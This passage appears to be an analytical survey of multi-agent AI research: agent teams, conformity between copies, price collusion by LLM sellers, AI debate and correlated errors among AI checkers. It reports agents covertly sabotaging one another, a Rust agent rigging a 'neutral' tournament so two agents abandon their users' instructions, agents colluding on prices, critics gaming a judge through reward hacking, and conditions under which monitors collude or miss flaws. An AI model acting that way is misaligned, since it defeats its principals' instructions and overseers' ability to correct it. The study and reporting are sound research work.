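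With the model Mythos Preview, the team found 266 flaws while processing 27 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. Agents working independently found 21 flaws with 6.5 million tokens. The team used about 100,000 tokens per flaw and the independent agents about 310,000, but this comparison favors the team because the independent agents were told to search only the core code of each project. The team could look wherever flaws seemed easiest to find, and about half of the flaws it found were outside the core. Within the core code, Anthropic judged the number of tokens per flaw to be similar.

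The two methods found only 12 flaws in common, so using both would have found many more than using the independent agents alone. The team's agents also built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, but none of them depended on the others' work, so one agent missing a flaw did not invalidate what another had found.

Agents building a single program depend on one another. Anthropic had teams of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours writing a text-based fantasy game. The number of pairs that could get in each other's way rises from 45 with 10 agents to 3,160 with 80. With the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, larger teams got a smaller share of their proposed changes into the shared code. Teams of 80 proposed 876 changes with Sonnet 4.6 and 980 with Opus 4.6 but completed few of them, often because the changes conflicted.

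Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided most conflicts because they hardly worked together and each kept mostly to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and completed most of their changes. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad. The number of completed changes is therefore a poor measure of whether a team has produced anything useful.

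Martin and colleagues set 1,000 agents to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, and a computer could check their work. Other agents wrote a game, but they had no comparable way to check whether it was fun.

### Copies that make the same choice

The same study offers some of the most direct evidence of conformity between copies. In an early version of the game project, 30 agents started at the same time, and 18 of them gave their branch (a separate working copy of the code) the same name. When Anthropic asked agents to write short stories on any subject, several in different runs chose the title "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In another test, agents were asked to make something impressive, and over half built either a program that simulates light or a compiler that can compile itself. Although the agents could talk to one another, those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

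Identical demands on a limited resource can cause problems, as Anthropic found when agents had to get jobs through a system with little capacity and had no other way to coordinate. The agents set up programs that requested a place about 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. Each agent's decision to request a place would often have made sense if the others had not done the same. In another experiment, agents playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same moment, even though they could communicate. In a pricing game, agents colluded to keep prices high.

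These examples are evidence against the assumption that many agents will make independent judgements. They do not show that copies would all turn against people at the same time, since choosing a title is very different from deciding whether to obey or deceive a principal. The agents also had nearly identical instructions and histories. Anthropic expects more variety in ordinary use, where agents have different backgrounds and come from different companies, but still expects them to act more alike than people would in the same situation.

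### Groups that fail to use what they know

Anthropic tested whether groups of four agents could combine what their members knew to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts known to all four agents favored the wrong option, while the facts known to only one agent favored the right one. The agents talked and then voted, in 400 episodes per model. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time. A single agent given all the facts chose correctly almost every time.

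For most models, the groups were right less than half the time after discussion, so they would have done better by tossing a coin. Human groups make the same mistake. They tend to discuss what everyone already knows, and a member with different information either keeps quiet or gives up too soon.

This matters for proposals in which AI reviewers check one another. If one reviewer out of four has evidence of a hidden flaw, but the reviewers must agree on a joint verdict before reporting, the evidence may never reach the person in charge. Drexler's version, in which a single report is enough to stop a plan, avoids this problem but produces more false alarms.

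Agents must also know whom to distrust. In a related experiment, an agent relied on reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Telling agents to be more sceptical might help them deal with a lying scout but would make them even less willing to listen to a lone dissenter.

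### Three agents with incompatible instructions

Anthropic based its open-conflict experiment on something it had seen in real use. Three copies of a model had to rewrite the same server software, each in a different programming language. At first, none knew about the others. They had four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 such episodes with each model.

All the models tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and sabotaged one another's work, sometimes covertly. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended by force, when one agent shut the others out, or were still unresolved after four hours. In other runs, all but one of the agents gave up. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, with all three agents agreeing on a way out.

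In some runs, agents using the newer models, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, first won by force, then reversed what they had done and made peace. More capable agents can do damage faster, so a person might have less time to step in before the agents change course.

Truces had very different consequences for the people who gave the instructions. In many successful episodes, the agents removed their harmful code, explained the misunderstanding and asked a person to intervene. In several Mythos 5 episodes, they settled the matter among themselves by holding a tournament to see which language performed best. In one of these, the agent using Rust looked for criteria that would appear neutral but probably favour Rust. The other two agents lost, accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions.

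| How the conflict ended | Who decided which language to use |
|---|---|
| Force | The agent that shut the others out |
| All but one gave up | The most persistent agent |
| Truce with an appeal to a person | People |
| Truce by tournament | The agents |

Agents can resolve a conflict peacefully without people controlling the outcome. The tournament was orderly and did less damage than the sabotage, but two of the three principals lost without having a say. The outcome resembles, on a small scale, the scenario in Yudkowsky's objection, in which AIs with different goals reach a bargain that leaves people out. The resemblance is limited because these agents had no goals beyond their instructions and their users could presumably have overruled them afterwards.

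It was also not wrong in itself for an agent to stop following its instruction, since no outcome could have satisfied all three users. Human engineers might settle such a dispute among themselves too, but their managers would expect to hear about it before anyone discarded the losing side's work. An agent that never yields will keep fighting, and one that yields too easily lets other agents talk it out of doing what its principal wants. Stopping to ask a human avoids both problems, provided someone answers. This corresponds to waiting for the human's decision in the off-switch game.

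The 98% figure therefore measures how often the agents made peace and does not show how often people stayed in charge. Anthropic does not give separate totals for tournaments and appeals to people. The share of episodes in which agents stopped and left the decision to a person would be more useful for assessing control.

Less dramatic conflicts also arise when each user has a separate agent. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) simulated everyday tasks such as sharing a computing budget or placing a group food order, using models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. In all four environments, the group did worse when each user had an agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people. No single remedy worked in every environment. Appointing a leader and clearly stating priorities helped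 with the shared budget, while preventing agents from ordering before they had read their messages helped with food orders.

The comparison suggests that dividing work among agents with different principals has a drawback even when nobody is hostile. But using a single agent for everybody is not always an option, since rival companies or governments are unlikely to trust the same one with their affairs.

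### What the laboratory leaves out

Most of these experiments use copies of one model. Copies may find it easier to make peace because each can guess how the others reason, or they may all escalate in the same way. Tewolde and colleagues mixed models from different companies, but in simple games. The software conflict involved only Claude models, so it doesn't show how a Claude agent would deal with another developer's agent that never offers a truce.

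The runs are also short. Most of the games last 20 rounds or fewer, the software conflict lasts four hours, and the game project lasts 12 hours. An agent that works for months could build a reputation, come to trust particular partners or learn which ones it can exploit. Its users might also notice a problem and change its instructions, which rarely happens in these experiments.

The stakes in these experiments are invented, and the agents may treat them that way. Famous games such as the prisoner's dilemma appear often in the text that models learn from, so a model may repeat a familiar answer instead of weighing the situation. Small changes in wording can also have large effects. Rehm asked agents to vote on a law that would remove them from the group, and a single added sentence raised their approval from 2.5% to 91%. Results from one version of a prompt therefore cannot establish that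 a model is consistently willing to cooperate or to sacrifice itself.

Finally, experimenters create the conflicts they study. The 120 episodes per model show what agents did once they had incompatible instructions, but not how often users give them such instructions. In a company, access limits or an attentive colleague might prevent the conflict or end it within minutes. But agents with access to more valuable systems could do more harm in those minutes than they could in the laboratory.

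## Evidence from markets on collusion without instruction

Pricing is the best-measured test of whether agents collude without being told to, because overcharging has an agreed scale of harm, unlike a quarrel between agents over server software. If researchers know what a product costs to make and how buyers respond to its price, they can calculate the prices that competition and a monopoly would lead to, then compare the agents' prices with both.

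Many of the experiments use the same artificial market, which Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues used in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). Two sellers set prices at the same time, round after round. Each unit costs 1 to produce, and buyers prefer cheaper products but do not all switch to the cheapest. In the Nash equilibrium of a single round, both sellers charge about 1.47, which counts as the competitive price. A monopolist that owned both products would charge about 1.92. Calvano and colleagues measure profits on a similar scale:

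profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A gain of 0% means full competition, and 100% means the sellers earn as much as a monopolist would.

### How patient a cartel must be

Suppose n sellers offer identical products and all charge the monopoly price, which brings in a total profit of Π per round. Each gets Π/n. A seller that undercuts the others by a penny wins every customer and takes almost all of Π once. The others then cut their prices to cost for good, and nobody earns anything again. Let δ be the weight a seller puts on the next round's profit compared with this round's. It is below 1 if the seller prefers money sooner or if the market might close. Keeping to the high price is worth

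Π/n × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = Π / (n(1 − δ)).

This is at least Π, the reward for undercutting, if

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The weight each seller gives to future profits must be at least 0.5 for two sellers, 0.67 for three and 0.875 for eight, so larger cartels should be harder to sustain. Every member has to meet the minimum, so one impatient seller is enough to break a cartel of patient ones.

The condition shows only that a cartel could last. Competitive pricing is also an equilibrium at any value of δ, so to collude, sellers that cannot communicate must still settle on the same high price. Settling on one should be easier for copies of one model, which may choose the same price, than for a group of different models.

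Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, give a version for two sellers that may miss some of each other's price cuts:

δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − C + ρ(C − N))

Here D is a seller's profit in the round when it undercuts, C its profit from colluding, N its profit under competition, and ρ the chance that the rival notices the cut. With identical products, the right-hand side becomes 1/(1 + ρ). The weight needed is then 0.5 if the rival notices every cut and 0.67 if it notices half of them. Missing half the cuts therefore hinders collusion between two sellers as much as adding a third competitor would.

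### Algorithms that learn by trial and error

Calvano and colleagues tested pricing programs that used Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps a table of how profitable each price has proved in each situation. It usually picks the best price in the table but sometimes tries another at random, less and less often over time. The programs started with no information about the market, could not communicate, and had a record of only the previous round's prices. When they were set to value the next round's profit at 95% as much as the current round's, their profits rose above the competitive level by an average of 85% of the gap between competitive and fully collusive profits.

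High prices alone would not prove collusion, because the programs might simply have failed to learn that undercutting was profitable. Calvano and colleagues therefore waited until prices had settled, forced one program to cut its price for a single round, and observed the other's response. If both had been charging 1.78, the second program cut its own price by about 13% in the next round. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the program forced to cut its price ended up worse off, typically by 3% to 4% of its long-run profit. Programs without memory, which could not punish a price cut, priced almost competitively, as did programs that put little weight on future profits. At a weight of 0.35 the profit gain was only 16%, and in theory a cartel in this market needs a weight of at least about 0.4.

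The main doubt was about how long the programs took to learn. In a typical setting they took 850,000 rounds to settle, or almost a century if they changed prices every hour. Prices began to rise much earlier, but a firm would still lose money while its program experimented.

Other researchers questioned whether the result was robust. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) reviews studies in which similar prices arose because the programs had explored too little, or the outcome depended on whether a program also learned from prices it had not charged. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired seven other learning algorithms in every combination and let them sell identical products for ten million rounds. Prices ended up competitive in 25 of the 28 markets. This shows that learning from profits is not enough to produce a cartel,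 but it does not overturn the earlier finding, because Q-learning was not among the seven and identical products make undercutting more tempting.

### Language models as sellers

Language models need less time to learn in the market, because they have already learned a great deal about business in training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put GPT-4 agents in the same two-seller market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw recent prices and its own sales, and wrote plans for its next turn. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and did not mention collusion or that the competitor was also a machine.

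The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and how far above depended on wording that few firms would scrutinize. One version of the instructions repeated that profit was the priority, while the other added that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. Prices averaged 1.69 with the second version. They were substantially higher with the first, and the sellers earned close to monopoly profits. Impatience should weaken a cartel, but agents told that earlier profit is better than later profit charged about as much as agents not told this.

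To find out why the agents set high prices, Fish and colleagues went back to early rounds of finished runs and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars. This raised the agent's next price by about 0.04 on average, while a sentence about undercutting lowered it by about the same amount. These effects are small compared with the gap of 0.45 between competitive and monopoly prices. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned price wars.

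The finding has held up with newer models. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and got an average price of 1.79. Keppo and colleagues got 1.80 with a DeepSeek model. Sellers can also collude without fixing prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents chose how much of several products to supply, and they divided the market between them.

Not every model colludes. Lee tested the cheapest model from each of four developers in markets of four sellers, with as little reasoning as possible. The profit gain was 79% in markets of Claude agents, 72% for Gemini and 24% for DeepSeek. GPT markets had no profit gain, but buyers did not benefit because prices usually drifted above even the monopoly level.

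Whether pricing agents collude depends as much on their set-up as on the model. Bichler and colleagues compared agents that saw every past price and set a new one each round with agents that saw only a summary of their own results and updated their pricing every 25 rounds. The first group kept prices high even when the products were identical, while the second moved towards competitive prices. When the experimenters changed one feature at a time, the two changes that lowered prices most were hiding rivals' prices and summarising the history. These comparisons rest on five runs each, and results varied widely between runs.

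### High prices without much punishment

It is less clear that language models collude in the strict sense, by punishing undercutting enough to make it unprofitable. In the experiment by Fish and colleagues, after a rival cut its price by 10 cents, an agent lowered its own price in the next round by about 1 cent under the instructions that led to higher prices, and by a fifth of a cent under the other instructions. In Lee's markets, Claude and Gemini agents reacted to about half of new undercuts in the first 30 rounds but about a fifth in later rounds, so a rival that waited could take their customers at little risk.

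Some of the high prices did not benefit the sellers. Every Gemini agent opened at 3.00, and 4 of the 20 all-Gemini markets settled there, above the monopoly price of 2.05. Each seller earned less than half of what it would have earned under competition, yet described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium. Habit and a shared first guess explain these prices better than collusion does.

Buyers pay too much whether punishment or inertia keeps prices high, but the remedy differs. If sellers punish undercutting, a new seller that tries it will face a price war and may give up. A single determined competitor could bring prices down if the cause is inertia.

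### Do numbers and diversity break cartels?

The table compares the theory with two experiments. The competitive prices for three and five sellers follow from the market's demand formula.

| Sellers | Minimum δ, identical products | Competitive price | Average price, Keppo and colleagues | Excess over competitive price | Profit gain, Calvano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.47 | 1.80 | 22% | 85% |
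| 3 | 0.67 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 46% | 64% |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.33 | 1.63 | 23% | 56% |
| 5 | 0.80 | 1.31 | 1.51 | 15% | not tested |

Relative to the competitive price for each number of sellers, four language-model sellers overcharged about as much as two did, and three charged the full monopoly price. Five never settled on a common price within 1,000 rounds, but even the lowest price among them was well above the competitive level. Keppo and colleagues report an excess of only 11% for four sellers and 3% for five because they compare every market with the two-seller competitive price of 1.47, although competition among more sellers would push prices lower than that.

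Having more agents does seem to hinder collusion. The difficulty lay in finding a common price, which took two DeepSeek agents 195 rounds on average and four agents 542. The patience condition was not the obstacle, since both studies set δ at 0.95, which is enough for a cartel of 20.

The effect of diversity depends on how the sellers differ. Two DeepSeek agents set prices 22% above the competitive level. This excess fell to 10% when one agent optimized only for the current round, and to 7% when one had no access to its rival's past prices. When a DeepSeek agent was paired with a Q-learning program, the excess was 2% to 8%. These results agree with the theory, but pairing a large model with a smaller one left the excess at 21%. With GPT-5-mini, Keppo and colleagues found that differences in patience or information still lowered the excess, but only from 57% to 36% and 42%.

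Using models from different companies was a weak safeguard. In Lee's study, the average profit gain was 31% in mixed markets and 40% in single-model markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Two Gemini and two Claude agents together reached 92%, more than either model did alone. Two of the mixtures that included GPT agents had gains slightly below zero. Only the market with one agent from each of the four companies, which had a gain of 2%, showed a statistically significant drop compared with single-model markets, and that drop is no longer significant after correcting for the number of mixtures tested.

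This suggests that, for anyone hoping to use Drexler's conditions against collusion, agents' goals and the information they can see matter more than who made them.

### Agents that can talk

Real agents may also be able to send each other messages. In a pricing game Anthropic reported in August 2026, between three and eight agents bought at the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they could message each other privately, they began to collude almost at once. In the first round, one agent wrote that a price war "just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would serve which part of the market. By the third round, the agents had agreed on explicit price floors.

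In theory, the smallest of these groups would need a weight of 0.67 to keep such a bargain and the largest would need 0.875, so the larger groups should have found it harder. Messages remove the other obstacle, the need to guess a common price, but the bargain is still not binding because any agent could undercut the floor. Agents have also formed cartels in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated contest between vending-machine businesses.

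When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny through a public board that listed them, which Anthropic also counts as collusion. Matching prices alone would not prove collusion, because fierce competition between sellers of identical products also leads to a single price. The two can be told apart by how far that price lies above cost, but Anthropic reports neither this figure nor the number of runs. The private-channel result is stronger evidence because the agents stated what they were doing.

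### Petrol stations in Germany

Companies have used pricing software for years but rarely reveal what it does. The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where such software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) did not know which stations had bought it, so in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* they searched each station's record for a structural break, a sudden and lasting change in the signs of automated pricing. Most of the breaks occurred around the time the software spread.

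Simply comparing margins before and after the break could mislead, because a station might adopt the software in response to changes in its local market. Assad and colleagues therefore relied on adoption decisions at company headquarters, which affect whether a station gets the software but are less likely to reflect conditions in that station's market.

In a version of their paper from December 2020, Assad and colleagues reported that margins rose after petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms, but only at stations that had competitors. In another 2020 working paper, Assad, Clark and colleagues found that in towns with two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted an algorithm, but rose by 28% if both did. The 28% is a rise in the margin, not in the pump price, so a margin of 10 cents a litre would become 12.8 cents.

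This pattern is hard to explain if the software merely helped stations predict demand, because stations without competitors should have gained too. Clark and Ershov, two of the study's four authors, conclude more cautiously that adoption "may have softened competition". The data cannot show whether the programs punished price cuts as the simulated ones did. Software that reacts within minutes could have the same effect without any cartel, since undercutting is pointless if a rival matches the new price before many drivers have seen it. The adoption dates are also estimates.

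The software in this study predates language-model agents. Delta Air Lines has begun using generative AI to set some domestic fares, but Keppo and colleagues consider such uses too recent to have produced public data on a useful scale. The evidence on language-model sellers therefore comes from simulations, which leave out new competitors, regulatory intervention and customer complaints.

### What the law can reach

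Collusion is generally illegal only if competitors have made an agreement, as both Lee and Calvano et al. point out. Two firms that separately tell their agents to maximise profit have made no agreement, even if their prices reach the level a cartel would set. The economist Timo Klein, quoted by Fish et al., considers this the hardest kind of algorithmic collusion to prosecute, because a firm may not know what strategy its program has learned. Asking the program may not help, since GPT-4 answered no when Fish et al. asked whether it would lead a merchant into collusion.

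The price floors in Anthropic's game look much more like an agreement, and the messages would be evidence of it. But a court would still have to decide whether an agreement between two programs binds owners who never knew about it.

Antitrust law applies more readily to what people do with pricing software than to parallel pricing by the software itself. The US Department of Justice sued RealPage, which sells rent-setting software to landlords, over information sharing between competitors. One law firm warns clients that it is a red flag to adopt a pricing tool on the understanding that competitors will use it too. Daniel Glad, a senior official at the department, said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance", and that a company's antitrust programme is not serious if nobody there understands how its pricing technology works. Such warnings put pressure on firms to examine their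 agents, but they do not make parallel pricing illegal.

Extending the law to cover collusion without instruction would raise the question of whom to blame. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini agents did the most to keep prices high, but Claude and DeepSeek agents priced a few cents lower and earned more. A rule that punished whoever led prices upwards would therefore miss the sellers that profited most.

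Regulators could instead tell firms what to put in their agents' instructions. Keppo and colleagues found that a simple instruction to avoid collusion cut the average price of two patient GPT-5-mini agents from 2.31 to 1.04, barely above cost. Lee describes another experiment in which a ban in the agents' instructions did not reduce collusion but outside enforcement did. Firms also have little reason to add an instruction that lowers their profits, and authorities might struggle to verify it. Restricting the data that agents receive seems more dependable, though prices that customers can see are hard to hide from competitors.

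### From cartels to collusion against overseers

These results are evidence that agents can coordinate without being told to, and sometimes without communicating, but they don't show that agents would collude against the people they work for. In the pricing experiments, each agent's instructions were to make money, and high prices usually did. The high prices harmed customers, but the agents were still obeying their principals, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether an agent would deceive its own principal.

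Sellers need little to form a cartel, because they all gain from higher prices and can see what the others charge. An agent assigned to monitor another agent has no such built-in reward for staying silent about what it finds. To collude, it would need an aim that conflicts with its instructions, the other agent would have to share that aim or offer something in return, and each would need a way to tell that the other was willing.

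Colluding agents would also risk exposure. Suppose they share the gains of a secret scheme as sellers share a monopoly profit, and people have a chance x of discovering and ending it in each round. The weight each agent gives the next round then falls from δ to δ(1 − x). If δ is 0.95, a scheme among eight agents becomes unstable once x exceeds about 8%, and a scheme among three once x exceeds about 30%. Modest oversight could therefore break up a large group, but a small group is harder to deter. Agents that don't care about later rewards, or that stay silent from habit, would not respond to these incentives at all.

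Principals can choose what the agents see, an advantage customers don't have. Sellers enforce collusion by watching each other's prices, and in the formula from Keppo and colleagues the required weight rises to 1 as the chance of detection falls to zero. If an agent can report misconduct to people without the other agents finding out, the others cannot punish it. The agent loses that protection if people's response reveals who reported.

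## Experiments in which AI systems judge or argue against one another

An agent that monitors another can fail without colluding. It may not understand the work it is checking, or it may make the same mistake as the other agent. Researchers have tested whether AI systems can expose each other's errors to a weaker judge, and how often different systems make the same mistakes.

### Debate before a weaker judge

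Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems by having them argue against each other. Two systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A person who may know far less than either system decides which one said the most true and useful things, and that system wins while the other loses. The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, honesty is the best strategy for both debaters.

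Suppose one debater, Alice, says that there are 26 prime numbers up to 100. There are 25, but the judge has no time to count them. Alice must say how many lie in each half of the range. There are 15 up to 50 and 10 above 50, so she has to overstate one of these figures, and she says 15 and 11. Her opponent, Bob, replies that the second figure is wrong. Alice splits that range in turn, Bob again picks the half that contains the lie, and after seven splits Alice is defending a single claim, perhaps that 99 is prime. The judge divides 99 by 3, and Bob wins. For primes up to a million, about 20 splits would be enough.

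Irving and colleagues prove that with perfect debaters, a judge limited to quick calculations could settle any question in the class PSPACE. Computer scientists believe this class is much larger than the class of questions whose answers such a judge could check alone. In their first experiment, a program had to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels, and debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

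### Arguments too tangled to check

Bob won because he could work out which half was wrong. Suppose instead that Alice's argument has 100 steps, one of them is false, and neither debater can tell which. If Bob has to name the false step, he will be right one time in a hundred, even though both of them know that the argument fails. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, discuss this as the obfuscated arguments problem, which had already arisen in earlier experiments. Their solution changes the rules:

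1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true.
3. Alice picks an estimate that she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They debate that smaller claim in the same way, until they reach something the judge can settle.

Bob can now cast doubt on the conclusion without finding the false step. He can call each step 99% likely, which is accurate, so Alice cannot show that any estimate is wrong. The conclusion needs all 100 steps to be true, so it remains in doubt. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice without much more computing power than she has.

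An honest Alice can also lose. If all 100 steps are true but she cannot demonstrate it, her argument looks the same as the flawed one, and the protocol rejects both. To win, she needs a stable argument, whose conclusion still holds after small changes in the probabilities. For example, a programmer might provide so many tests that together they make it very likely the code works, even if any single test proves little. Some true claims may have no such argument. A revision in July 2026 corrected an error in the main theorem by redefining stability. The theorem does not establish whether language models would learn these strategies in training.

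### People as judges

In early experiments, people answered questions about a text that only the debaters could read in full. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) notes that debates of one or two turns had not significantly improved judges' accuracy. Longer debates did better. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work and reports that debates between language models also helped weaker judges in 2024 when the debaters had a hidden text to quote from. Without such a text, judges who saw a debate did not consistently do better than judges who answered the question without a debate. Some of the early success may therefore have come from debaters giving judges evidence rather than exposing bad reasoning.

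In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, nobody had hidden evidence. People chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological subject, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half started with a false belief about the subject. Several AI models also judged this kind of debate. The table shows their results when the experimenters gave them no beliefs.

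| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. Advice from a single AI that argued for one statement did not help people (51.3% before, 48.8% after). But judging by the percentages, there were only about 90 human judges, too few to show that 57.6% accuracy is better than the 50% expected by chance. Debate corrected some mistaken beliefs but did not make people reliable. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, brought accuracy to 65.3%, while letting them discuss the debate added nothing.

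An earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which used claims about COVID-19, also found that debate led to more accurate judgments than one-sided advice. When a single AI adviser contradicted people who held mainstream views, those people's accuracy fell from 65.5% to 52.6%.

Debaters can also win through how they present their case. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or an early framing of the case. These tactics moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them, whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect.

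Two features of the design limit this result. Liu and colleagues kept only debates whose style had already swayed at least one AI judge, so the effect may be larger than usual. They also left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so nobody pointed out the fallacies, which debate relies on the opponent to do. The result shows that people can be manipulated, but not how much a good reply would reduce the effect.

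### AI judges and AI critics

Debate helps some AI judges and misleads others. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model solved programming and logic problems, a critic agreed or disagreed with its answer, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. Compared with a judge that heard only the solver's side, debate helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to repeat its objections without checking them.

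Where debate helped, judges approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference. This fits poorly with the theory, in which the power of debate comes from following an argument through many rounds. But five pairings is a small sample, and the problems may have been simple enough for one objection to settle them.

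Debate may matter more when developers use it in training. A model rewarded for convincing a judge can learn to exploit the judge's errors instead of doing better work. Researchers call this reward hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. In one version, the judge saw only the solution. In another, it also saw a critique written by the model being trained, which as critic earned rewards for persuading the judge that the solution was wrong.

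| Training method | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers instead of a judge | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between an AI judge and an answer key. After accuracy peaked, the judge without a critic became steadily worse at recognising correct solutions, and accuracy fell even as rewards rose. Adding the critic kept the judge reliable for much longer, and accuracy held up. This second result is more useful because developers without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

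Kenton and colleagues had to impose a word limit on the critic to make this work. In preliminary runs without one, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every debate because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but also kept the critic from explaining complicated objections. Weakening the judge further made reward hacking faster, but an extra round of debate offset this effect, so rebuttals may be more useful when the judge is very weak.

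### How much a second checker adds

In many of these experiments, the debaters were copies of one model, so neither could point out a mistake that both missed. Using different models should help, as Drexler argues in his case for diverse systems. How much it helps depends on whether the models miss different mistakes.

Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of the flaws in a set of plans. If their misses are unrelated, the second checker catches 90% of what the first one missed, and only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of flaws get past both. If the two always miss the same flaws, 10% get past both and the second checker adds nothing. In between, the share that both miss is

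p² + r × p(1 − p),

where p is the share that each misses and r is the correlation between their misses, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical.

Measurements of r vary widely. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The best evidence of diversity comes from *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), where the errors of a Claude and a Gemini model had a correlation of 0.12. But that estimate is based on only 62 tasks, so the true figure could plausibly be as high as 0.36.

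The next table applies these correlations to the two checkers who each miss 10% of flaws.

| Correlation | Source of the figure | Flaws that both miss, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unrelated misses | 10 |
| 0.12 | *Response drift across frontier large language models* | 21 |
| 0.39 | Kohli | 45 |
| 0.77 | *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 79 |
| 1 | Identical misses | 100 |

None of the three studies measured missed flaws in plans, so the table shows only the rough scale of the effect. At Kohli's correlation, a second checker would still catch more than half of the flaws the first one missed, but 45 would get through, rather than the 10 expected if the checkers were independent.

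Further checkers add less and less. If k judges have an average correlation r, they carry about as much information as

k / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

independent judges. For Kohli's nine models this comes to 2.2, and no number of extra judges with the same correlation could raise it above 2.6. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single model (71.8%), whereas independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Kohli counts the majority opinion of 100 people as the right answer, so some of these shared errors may be defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence.

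### Similar models make similar mistakes

When two models are both wrong, they also tend to be wrong in the same way. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, when random choice would have given 33%. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

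This makes voting a poor way to combine them. In the Colombian test, the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model reached 90.5%. Yet for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, so voting discarded some correct answers. Sending every disagreement to a person would preserve those answers but create a great deal of work. In *SLMJury* (2026), which tested small models as judges, the best jury of three was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best judge alone.

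Discussion can make better use of diversity than voting can. Carro and colleagues gave AI judges true or false beliefs about a topic and let panels of seven discuss a debate they had read. Accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels that mixed models from three companies, but fell from 50.9% to 48.1% in panels of copies of one model. Judges in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones in panels of copies, but gave up wrong answers more often in mixed panels. This fits the conformity Anthropic observed between copies. The mixed panels also had different personas, so the choice of models may not explain the whole difference.

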